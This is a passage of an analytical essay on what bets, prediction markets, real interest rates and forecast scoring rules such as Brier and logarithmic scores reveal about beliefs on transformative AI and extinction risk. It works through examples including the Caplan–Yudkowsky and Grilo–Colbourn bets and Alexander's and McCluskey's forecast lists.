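To separate the two, Maresca ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 as traders. Every trader saw 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%, so traders were about equally well informed whether the market settled in four days or two years. They could also put their money in a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one paying about 10% on average.

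Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years increased the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, from about 2.0 to 2.8. Theory had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Paying interest at the safe rate eliminated 83% of the increase. The effect on participation was much larger. At the end of trading, traders had 75% of their wealth in the short markets but 17% in the long ones, and paying interest raised the long-market figure to 62%.

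Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The simulation makes it plausible that interest keeps traders in a market, but I would be more cautious about applying the 0.72 points to a real market on AI.

The simulation's traders had good evidence about the true probability, whereas traders in an AI market may have very little. It also stopped at two years, and language models may not weigh a long wait as people do.

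### Thin markets, unpaid debts and who offers to bet

The median Kalshi market in Le's data had only 47 trades in its lifetime. In a market this thin, the last price may be old or reflect one person's opinion, and it is easier to manipulate. If someone spends a few hundred dollars to push up the price of a five-year AI contract, anyone who bets against the new price may have to wait years for the profit. Paying interest brings in more traders, but it only partly solves the problem. In Maresca's simulation, the final gap between the best buying and selling prices was 1.3 cents in short markets, 2.7 cents in long ones and 2.3 cents in long ones that paid interest.

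Markets do protect traders from a loser who won't pay. Polymarket, for example, backs each pair of "yes" and "no" contracts with one unit of its dollar token, so the winner's money is there from the start. Private bettors who hold their own stakes, as the growth bettors do, can keep earning interest on them but have to trust each other to pay. If the believer thinks the doubter will pay with probability q when he loses, her break-even probability becomes 1/(1 + bq). At 4:1 odds (b = 4) and a 75% chance of payment, it rises from 20% to 25%. If the doubter is equally unsure of her, he should bet only if he thinks the event has less than about a 16% chance. Mutual distrust can therefore prevent a bet between two people who disagree.

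People who offer bets tend to be more confident, more comfortable with risk and better able to spare the money than others who hold opinions, and some enjoy a public argument. In pilot runs of Maresca's experiment, simulated traders with a low tolerance for risk rarely bet, so he left them out of the main experiment. A researcher who thinks transformative AI is 20% likely by 2033 has no reason to take either side at 4:1, so her view won't appear in any list of bets at those odds.

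An open offer also tends to attract people who strongly disagree with it or know something the person offering doesn't. Someone who offers 4:1 against an AI breakthrough and immediately hears from an engineer at a leading laboratory should probably reconsider his probability before agreeing to the bet.

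## Bets that one side could not collect or enjoy

A dollar won in a bet on transformative AI may be worth less to one side than to the other, although odds are normally calculated as if it were worth the same whoever wins. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect if she is right, because she and the loser will both be dead. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich could collect, but the money might hardly matter to her by then.

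### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Suppose a believer risks $1 to win $4, and a dollar would be worth half as much to her in the world where she wins. Her $4 then feels like $2 today, so she breaks even when 2p = 1 − p. Her break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. More generally, if a dollar in the winning world is worth v times as much as in the losing one, she breaks even at odds of b:1 when

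p = 1/(1 + bv).

If v is 0.1, she needs to be 71% sure. If v is zero, as it is after extinction, no odds are good enough.

If money also loses half its value for the sceptic, losing $4 hurts him only as much as losing $2 does now, so he too breaks even at 33%. Odds of 8:1 would bring both break-even points back to 20%.

Economists often assume that a dollar's value halves when a person's income doubles. On that assumption, the problem barely affects the 4:1 bet in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, because the bet settles early in a boom, while people still have plenty of use for money. If the believers' incomes are 15% higher when they win, v is 1/1.15 and their break-even probability is 22%.

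Holden Karnofsky's 5:1 bet with Bryan Caplan covers both very good and very bad outcomes. Caplan reports that Karnofsky is undecided about which kind AI will bring. If world output quadruples and Karnofsky's income keeps pace, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to him as it is now, while if both halve, it is worth twice as much. If he thinks the two are equally likely, a dollar won is worth 1.125 times as much on average, which lowers his break-even probability from about 17% to about 15%. Because the bet covers both outcomes, the changes in the dollar's value to him nearly cancel out.

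### Paying first

In a bet on human extinction, the sceptic usually pays in advance. He gives the believer money now, and she repays a multiple of it at the deadline if extinction hasn't happened. If the world ends, she has had the use of the money. The economist Garett Jones, writing on Econlib (2012), called this "uninsurance", because the believer collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. For a twelve-year contract, he suggested repaying $2 per dollar if the believer can offer collateral and perhaps $4 if she can't. These are annual interest rates of about 6% and 12%, so distrust would roughly double the rate.

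Instead of betting, the sceptic could invest X at an annual return r and have (1 + r)^t X after t years. If he thinks the event has probability p, the bet pays him (1 − p)kX on average. The two are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^t / k.

He gains from the bet if he thinks the event is less likely than this. If the repayment rises with inflation, r should also be a return after inflation.

In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins outright if any biological, "non-uploaded humans" are still on the Earth's surface, so a planet inhabited only by emulations wouldn't give him an automatic win. Neither side can argue that everyone is living in a simulation or that a hidden AI is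 deceiving them. If either man dies, his claim or debt passes to his heirs.

Caplan sees this mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below 5.5% a year. At that rate he could double his money by 2030 without betting. If he could earn only 2%, he would break even at a 35% chance of extinction, so his willingness to bet doesn't show whether he thinks that chance is one in a million or one in four.

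We can learn even less from Yudkowsky's side of the bet. In a comment on the post, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world surviving, to take advantage of both records. He added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

Vasco Grilo proposed a larger version to Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI. Grilo describes it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In 2024 he sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation.

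Grilo assumed that he could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation in shares. Over the bet's 3.67 years, €1 in shares would grow to about €1.20. The bet would return €2 for each €1 unless humanity went extinct, so it would match shares on average if the risk of extinction over that period were 40% (1 − 1.20/2). He puts the risk at one in ten million a year, far below that.

A forum user named Ryan later suggested that Grilo send him $50,000. Ryan would pay back $75,000 if AI could not automate the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. He had calculated the repayment by applying 4.5% annual interest for five and a half years, then adding a fifth of the total. At that interest rate, Grilo would break even if the probability of such automation by 2031 were about 15%.

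Grilo declined. The sum was a large part of his savings, and he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, although he doubted that this would lead to explosive growth. He also thought shares might return about 10% a year. At 10%, $50,000 would grow to about $84,000, so accepting would leave him worse off even if he were certain that the automation would not happen.

The table compares the three sets of terms with a second bet of Colbourn's, this one with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The last column assumes the sceptic could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Every figure is after inflation except those for Ryan's offer, which did not adjust for it.

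| Sceptic and believer | Paid now | Repaid | Years | Annual return if repaid | Sceptic's break-even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 40% |
| Grilo and Ryan (offer) | $50,000 | $75,000 | 5.5 | 7.7% | 13% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | Under 4 | About 20% | About 40% |

Three of these bets double the sceptic's money, but Caplan's first bet is a far worse deal for him than the other two because the wait is longer. Two-to-one odds on a prepaid bet are therefore of very little use to a reader who doesn't also know the date.

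Ryan chose automated engineering because he wanted an event that would happen while people could still intervene. Grilo asked why that mattered if Ryan received the money at the start. Another advantage of an early milestone is that everyone is still around to see who was right. But as Grilo's answer shows, it is a different claim, because he could lose a bet on software engineers and still be right about extinction.

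A commenter under Caplan's post described another bet. He gave Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and it does not destroy the world. This bet comes closer to testing whether such an AI would be fatal, and the commenter would be alive to collect. But the commenter acknowledged that the bet depends mostly on whether anyone builds such an AI.

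### Is it only a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is the same as borrowing at about 7.2% a year. According to the post, the debt would be worthless both after extinction and in a future so abundant that money no longer matters.

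If the believer borrows X from a bank at interest rate i for t years, she owes (1 + i)^t X if the world survives and nothing if it ends. A bet that pays her X now and requires her to repay kX if the world survives is cheaper than the loan only if k is less than (1 + i)^t. This comparison doesn't depend on her probability of extinction. Raising k to make the bet a tougher test of her belief won't work, because she can borrow from the bank instead.

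A prepaid bet on the end of the world can suit both sides even if neither expects the world to end. If the person who pays up front can earn 5% on his savings, and the person who would repay him later can't borrow for less than 25%, a bet that amounts to a loan at 15% interest suits them both.

Colbourn said banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was irregular. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral if the price fell. Even at 15%, he would have repaid only about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan, well below the €20,000 plus inflation he promised Grilo.

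His main reply was that a public bet, unlike a private loan, could show that he took the danger seriously and persuade others to do so. He also thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than twice as much in 2028. These are sensible reasons to accept unfavorable terms, but they make the terms a poor guide to his beliefs. If he valued a euro equally in both years, he would break even at a 50% chance of extinction. But he also expected his investments to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived. If they did, he could repay the money and come out ahead whatever the true chance of extinction.

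The sceptic has to worry about getting paid, especially since a believer who thinks the end is near has little reason to keep any money for afterwards. If he thinks she will repay with probability q when she loses, his break-even probability falls to

p = 1 − (1 + r)^t / (kq).

Grilo expected to receive about 90% of what the bet promised, which lowers his break-even from 40% to 34%. Since he thinks extinction is so unlikely, nearly all his risk is that Colbourn won't pay. Ted Sanders, another commenter on Caplan's first bet, likewise thought the main risk in that bet was that one of the men, or his estate, would forget it or not bother to settle it in 2030.

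Collateral can reduce this risk, but if the believer has to lock away enough cash to guarantee repayment, she has no extra money to spend. A house is better, because she can live in it while it secures the debt. For believers who own land, iter.ca suggests a balloon mortgage, which works roughly this way, with most or all of the repayment due at the end. Colbourn had heard that a private contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable, so Grilo has to rely mainly on Colbourn's reputation.

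Caplan thinks that people who really expected extinction would borrow enormous sums to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. This is weak evidence that people who predict extinction are less sure than they sound, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction also sees a 50% chance of surviving and still owing the money.

### Interest rates as a bet by everyone

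If enough people did borrow for this reason, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI. They start from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, whether from impatience or because they may die before it arrives. σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If σ is 1, that value halves when consumption doubles, as in the calculation for the growth bet.

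With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates.

A risk of extinction raises ρ instead. Chow and his co-authors imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average. She would want to borrow until the interest rate reached 100%, which gives the same terms as a one-year prepaid bet with k equal to 2.

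Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates, taken from inflation-linked bonds, with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. The sample is smaller than it looks, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) added surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries and found a similar link.

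None of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year, so applying the pattern to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. The evidence on extinction is even less direct, because it comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that a whole bond market would respond to a threat to everyone.

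The authors then put a forecast of AI into a simple economic model. In the forecast, transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, and the annual chance then rises in steps to 4%. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that annual growth jumps to 30%. The model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never comes.

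The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Since the model's rate is too high even without AI, the authors rely on the difference AI makes, which is about three points. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 would add 13. Whether the AI is dangerous hardly affects the rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of extinction on arrival goes from 0% to 100%.

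If the model is roughly right, investors in 2022 were not expecting transformative AI within ten years. But it can't distinguish well between small probabilities. A 20% chance by 2043 would add 1.1 points to the rate, and a 10% chance only half a point. The actual rate rose by two points during 2022, which the authors attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

Later bond yields, the annual returns bonds offer at their current prices, don't suggest that investors expected an imminent transformation either. Long-term US government bonds yielded around 4.25% on average in 2023 and 2024, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). That figure includes compensation for inflation, so the real rate was lower.

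### Why rates might fall instead

Low interest rates are evidence against short timelines only if expecting AI would raise them. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker objects that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar could buy a cure for ageing in 2040, people might save more now. A dollar would then be worth more after the transformation, whereas the believer's break-even rose from 20% to 33% in the case where it would be worth less.

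Another objection is that only some people would get rich. In Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain how this can happen. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more.

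Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the wealthy, who have more influence on asset prices, would want to spend more now if they expected to become much richer, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. The second argument is less convincing if growth is 11% a year.

An earlier model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives the opposite result. In this model, richer households control more AI labour when transformative AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes interest rates up. The direction of the effect on interest rates therefore depends on who will own the AI, and nobody can infer that from bond prices.

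Andrews and Farboodi measured how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new AI models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Falls this large across the range of bonds would be fairly unlikely by chance over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039). The evidence was weaker over 30 days on either side (p = 0.132).

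They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mostly around the first group, where the 15-day result was much stronger (p = 0.007). Investors may therefore have been reacting to the pace of AI, but Chow and colleagues' argument implies that faster progress should have raised yields.

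The releases may have made investors less worried about extinction. The paper tested this by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones due on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did move at long maturities, so less worry about extinction can't be the whole explanation.

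In their simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.5 points, and it is hard to believe that news of AI improving would lower expected growth that much. The authors also consider other explanations, such as AI profits going to rich households that save a lot, or faster growth making government debt safer, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

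*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* casts some doubt on the pattern. Björkegren found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Including these releases made the overall effect much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi, however, report that their results were similar after they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open-weight. The outcome may therefore depend on which releases and years a researcher includes.

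The uncertainty about direction also matters to anyone betting on AI through the bond market. Chow and colleagues suggest betting that interest rates will rise, for example by selling long-term bonds short (borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later). Using a common rule of thumb, they estimate that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund of 20-year inflation-linked bonds by 60%. An exact calculation for a single payment due in 20 years, with a starting yield of 1.6%, gives a fall of about 44%, which would still be a large profit for the seller.

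But the seller has to wait for other investors to agree with her, and she could run out of money first. As the essay on Strange Loop Canon points out, someone who expects AI to kill everyone without warning must also expect that other investors will never find out she was right. If Maresca's 2026 model is correct, she could even be right about explosive growth and still lose money as rates fall. Borrowing at a fixed rate avoids both problems, since later market moves don't affect her, but she still has to find a lender.

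## Scoring a list of five-year predictions

At the end of *Five More Years* (2018), Alexander wrote that he was tired of offers to bet on his predictions and would consider only those with overwhelmingly good odds. He invited people who disagreed to publish their own probabilities, and McCluskey did so for most of the list. Comparing two lists is simpler than betting because nobody has to agree on odds or trust a loser to pay, but it still requires a rule for turning the probabilities and outcomes into a result.

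### Two scoring rules

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a claim probability q, her score for that claim is (q − x)², where x is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Her score for a list is the average of her scores for its claims. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

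The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If she gave a claim 80%, she scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, when it comes true and ln 0.2, or −1.61, when it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better, and always saying 50% gives −0.69 on each claim.

Simply measuring the gap between q and x might seem more natural, but it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes a claim is 70% likely expects an average gap of 0.42 if she says so, and only 0.30 if she says 100%. Under the Brier rule, if she believes p and says q, she expects a score of

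p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her stated probability doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero if she states her true belief and positive otherwise. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which rises until q reaches p and then falls, so she again does best by stating her true belief. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds that these rules encourage forecasters to make careful assessments.

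A prize for first place can remove the incentive to give honest probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes World Cup prediction tournaments in his university's mathematics department. With a few matches left, a player in third place has little to gain from honest probabilities and may do better to exaggerate them and hope to get lucky. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

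### Alexander against McCluskey

The first six forecasts on Alexander's list were yes-or-no claims about AI. The outcomes in the table are from his own grading in 2023. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety.

| Forecast for February 2023 | Alexander | McCluskey | True? | Alexander's Brier score | McCluskey's Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Average person can hail a self-driving car in at least one US city | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
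| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | No | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MIRI still exists | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
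| **Average** | | | | **0.06** | **0.17** |

Alexander won easily, and both men beat the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Nearly all of Alexander's lead comes from the predictions about the trucks and the car for sale. McCluskey, writing on Bayesian Investor, named the same two predictions as the ones where he had done much worse.

The logarithmic scores are −0.27 for Alexander and −0.50 for McCluskey. If the six claims are treated as independent, Alexander's probabilities imply a 20% chance of this exact combination of results, and McCluskey's imply a 5% chance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the logarithmic rule ranks forecasters by this combined probability.

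MacKay explains that the difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the factor by which one would multiply their bankroll by Kelly betting at the other's odds. Based on the same numbers, Alexander would have ended up with about four times his starting bankroll if McCluskey had offered odds matching his probabilities and Alexander had used the Kelly formula on each claim in turn.

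### Skill or luck

If Alexander's probabilities were exactly right, his expected Brier score was about 0.17. He got 0.06, the best possible score for those probabilities, because all six claims turned out the way he thought more likely. By his own numbers, there was only about a 20% chance of that.

If McCluskey's probabilities had been exactly right, his expected score would have been about 0.20. He did slightly better than that, so his score alone gives him no reason to think his probabilities were wrong. If they had been exactly right and the claims independent, Alexander would still have beaten him about 31% of the time.

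Four of the six claims concern self-driving vehicles, so the claims were not independent. McCluskey gave the trucks and the car for sale a 60% chance each. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 16%. If both depended entirely on whether the technology matured in time, it would be 40%. Alexander would have won whenever both failed. His lead therefore reflects something closer to one good judgment about self-driving than two.

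McCluskey found a clearer case of this among his own forecasts. He had also given ranges for 12 financial quantities, such as the oil price and Nvidia's revenue, and put an 80% chance on each range containing the true value. Four of the 12 true values fell outside their ranges. He had expected less than 10% inflation over the five years, and it was about 20%. He thought this one mistake was enough to explain all four misses.

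Alexander also graded himself, which affects the two men's scores more than the gap between them. If a stricter judge had ruled that the average person could not yet hail a self-driving car in any US city, Alexander's score would have risen from 0.06 to 0.16 and McCluskey's from 0.17 to 0.27. The gap would have stayed the same because both men had given that prediction an 80% chance.

A longer list helps, but less than one might hope. Alexander and McCluskey both gave probabilities for 53 yes-or-no claims, including ones on politics, economics and medicine, that Alexander later graded. On all 53, Alexander's Brier score is 0.151 and McCluskey's is 0.178.

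MacKay gives a simple test for such a gap. If two forecasters are equally good, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over N independent questions is at most d/√N, where d is the root-mean-square difference between their probabilities. For the six AI claims, this limit is 0.10 and the gap is 0.11. For all 53 claims, the limit is about 0.017 and the gap is 0.027.

MacKay begins to doubt that two forecasters are equally good when the gap between them exceeds two standard deviations. Alexander's lead over McCluskey is only about 1.7 standard deviations, and it is even weaker evidence because some of the questions are related. Alexander was probably the better forecaster in 2018, but I wouldn't bet much on him beating McCluskey on another list.

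### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be of little use. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred is elected. A second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5%, and one of the front-runners wins. She is less well calibrated, since one of her five 10% forecasts, or 20%, came true, but she told us much more about who the next pope would be.

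She gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. This ability is called discrimination, and the first forecaster, who said 1% to everyone, lacks it. The scoring rules reward both calibration and discrimination, and here they favor her, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against the first forecaster's 0.0099.

Alexander graded 63 yes-or-no forecasts, enough for a rough check of his calibration. The last column shows how many should have come true if his probabilities were right.

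| Probability he gave | Forecasts | Came true | Expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–10% | 16 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20–40% | 20 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 60–80% | 17 | 13 | 11.9 |
| 90–95% | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |

He did well, except that too few of the claims he thought unlikely but possible came true. Several of those claims were advances he had hoped for, such as a private space station that people regularly lived in.

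The Brier score for the list can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that came true. Here 23 of the 63 did, or 36.5%, so uncertainty is 0.232, the score someone would have received for giving every claim that probability. The other two parts are calculated by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and 36.5%. Both averages weight each group by its size.

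For Alexander, this gives 0.232 + 0.027 − 0.118 = 0.141. His ability to tell likely claims from unlikely ones cut his score by about half. Miscalibration added only 0.027, which may be due to chance. Each of his 12 groups has so few forecasts that a perfectly calibrated forecaster answering independent questions would show an average miscalibration of 0.028. His list therefore shows no sign of miscalibration, but it is too short to rule it out.

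Scores from lists with different questions are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin tosses, scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses scores about 0.10. The second looks better, since lower scores are better, but anyone worried about disasters would rather listen to the first.

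*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, a 2026 paper, supports this point with data from seven language models. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models for only 0.5%. We therefore learn very little from a person's published score of 0.10 unless we can also see the questions or someone else's score on them.

### One percent for Roe v. Wade

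Alexander gave a 1% chance that the Supreme Court would substantially overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 ruling on abortion rights. The Court overturned it in 2022. He had thought this would take two new Republican justices, a willingness to break openly with precedent, and more than five years. He later thought he should have said 5 to 10%.

The two scoring rules treat this mistake very differently:

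| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 5% | 0.90 | −3.0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |

When an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores only slightly worse than one of 10% under the Brier rule, because the score can't go above 1. The logarithmic penalty is twice as large at 1% as at 10%, and it has no limit. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that a forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinite penalty. After MacKay's department switched to logarithmic scores, some players gambled by claiming certainty near the end of the tournament and finished with scores of minus infinity.

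Alexander made 13 yes-or-no forecasts about US politics. His Brier score for them is 0.22, slightly better than always saying 50%. His logarithmic score is −0.79, worse than always saying 50%. The *Roe* forecast alone accounts for almost half the penalty, and without it his logarithmic score would be −0.47.

McCluskey also gave *Roe* 1%, so that question doesn't affect the comparison between them. On these 13 questions, Alexander scores slightly better under the Brier rule, but McCluskey scores better under the logarithmic rule. Alexander's Brier lead depends on counting one forecast twice, because the list had separate questions on whether Republicans and Democrats would win the presidency in 2020. If we drop either question, McCluskey wins under both rules.

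The logarithmic rule seems better suited to forecasts about rare catastrophes, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance scores only about 0.04 more than someone who gives it 5% if it doesn't happen, but 1.6 less if it does. The first forecaster would need to be right about 39 such events to make up for one miss like *Roe*.

The disadvantage is that one surprise or one disputed grade can decide a whole list's result. For a short list, I would report both scores.

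### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a forecaster gives every claim an 80% chance, and we want to know whether 80% of her claims come true or only 70%. The obvious test is to check whether more than 75% do. With 20 independent forecasts, this test gives the wrong answer about 30% of the time. With 100, it is wrong about 12% of the time, and reducing the error rate to 5% takes about 200.

Alexander gave exactly 80% to six of the claims he graded. At six every five years, he would need more than 160 years to collect 200 such claims. He could combine forecasts at different probabilities, but small errors would still be hard to detect because the Brier penalty is the square of the error. In a comment on his 2018 list, he said he had put Donald Trump's chance of re-election at about 25% and rounded it down to 20%. If 25% was right, the rounding added 0.0025 to his expected penalty on that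 question, which is far too little to notice.

MacKay makes the same point by comparing an ordinary forecaster with one who knows the true probabilities. If every true probability is 50% and the ordinary forecaster is always ten percentage points off, the ordinary forecaster still beats the perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. MacKay's own tournament had 64 matches. He won in 2010 by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

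These numbers all assume independent questions. If every pair of N forecasts has a correlation of r between their errors, their average tells us only as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent forecasts would. With r at 0.2, 200 forecasts are worth about five. Adding more barely helps, since the total can never exceed 1/r, which is also five.

This is why Bosse and colleagues, whose automated question-writing appeared earlier, want the outcomes in a question set to be as uncorrelated as possible. Paleka and colleagues show how a forecaster can exploit correlated outcomes. Someone answering questions in 2024 about US policy in 2025 could treat one result of the presidential election as certain and base every answer on it. Half the time she would pick the wrong result and do terribly, but the other half she might well top the rankings. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over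 several separate periods, so that a different event dominates each one, but this takes decades with five-year forecasts.

### The list for 2028

Most of Alexander's forecasts for 2028 have a deadline of 1 January 2028. Despite some vague wording, his probabilities can be compared with McCluskey's.

| Forecast | Alexander | McCluskey |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI visibly and directly moves a big economic indicator | 15% | 12% or 20% |
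| 350,000 Americans talk weekly to an AI they consider a romantic companion | 33% | 40% |
| AI makes a short cartoon clip roughly to order | 40% | 75% |
| AI makes a film to order, equal to big-budget ones | 2% | 6% |
| AI writes a paper good enough for a philosophy journal | 65% | 70% |
| AI writes poetry that Alexander can't tell from his favorite poets' | 70% | 80% |
| AI-designed drugs notably increase applications for approval | 20% | 15% |
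| AI is a bigger political issue than abortion | 20% | 55% |

With less than 15 months left, the cartoon clip forecast already looks true. By 2025, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo could turn a written description into a short video. The "stable memory" forecast also looks true in substance, because it allowed for "an internal scratchpad" instead. OpenAI's o3 and similar models have a kind of scratchpad, since they work through a problem in writing before they answer.

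The companion forecast seems more likely true than false. It requires only about one American in a thousand to qualify, and a reader told Alexander in 2023 that the companion app Replika already claimed 2 million active users. But that figure doesn't show how many users were American or how many considered the app a romantic partner.

The economic forecast remains open. US GDP per capita was still growing at an ordinary rate in early 2026, and bond yields fell around AI releases, whereas McCluskey's looser version of the forecast requires them to rise. Spending on data centres could also complicate the grading, because it adds to GDP before AI raises productivity.

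The prediction about a big-budget film is also unresolved, and the film is much harder to make than the clip. Alexander's example was a two-hour crossover between *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*, made for $2. If nobody makes one, his 2% and McCluskey's 6% will have almost the same Brier score, 0.0004 and 0.0036. If somebody does, both will score badly, but Alexander will score worse under the logarithmic rule.

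Alexander's and McCluskey's scores will differ far more on the political forecast. For a question with three possible answers, MacKay adds the squared errors for all three and halves the total. Alexander gave 20% to AI being the bigger issue, 20% to a tie and 60% to abortion. McCluskey gave the same outcomes 55%, 25% and 20%. If AI is bigger, Alexander scores 0.52 and McCluskey 0.15. If abortion is bigger, Alexander scores 0.12 and McCluskey 0.50.

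McCluskey expected faster progress than Alexander on most of the AI forecasts, as he had with self-driving vehicles in 2018, but this time it may help him. If the cartoon clip counts as true, he gains 0.30 on that question alone, nearly half of what he lost to Alexander on the first six forecasts for 2023. But a win on the 2028 list would again depend heavily on one judgment, in this case about how fast AI would improve.

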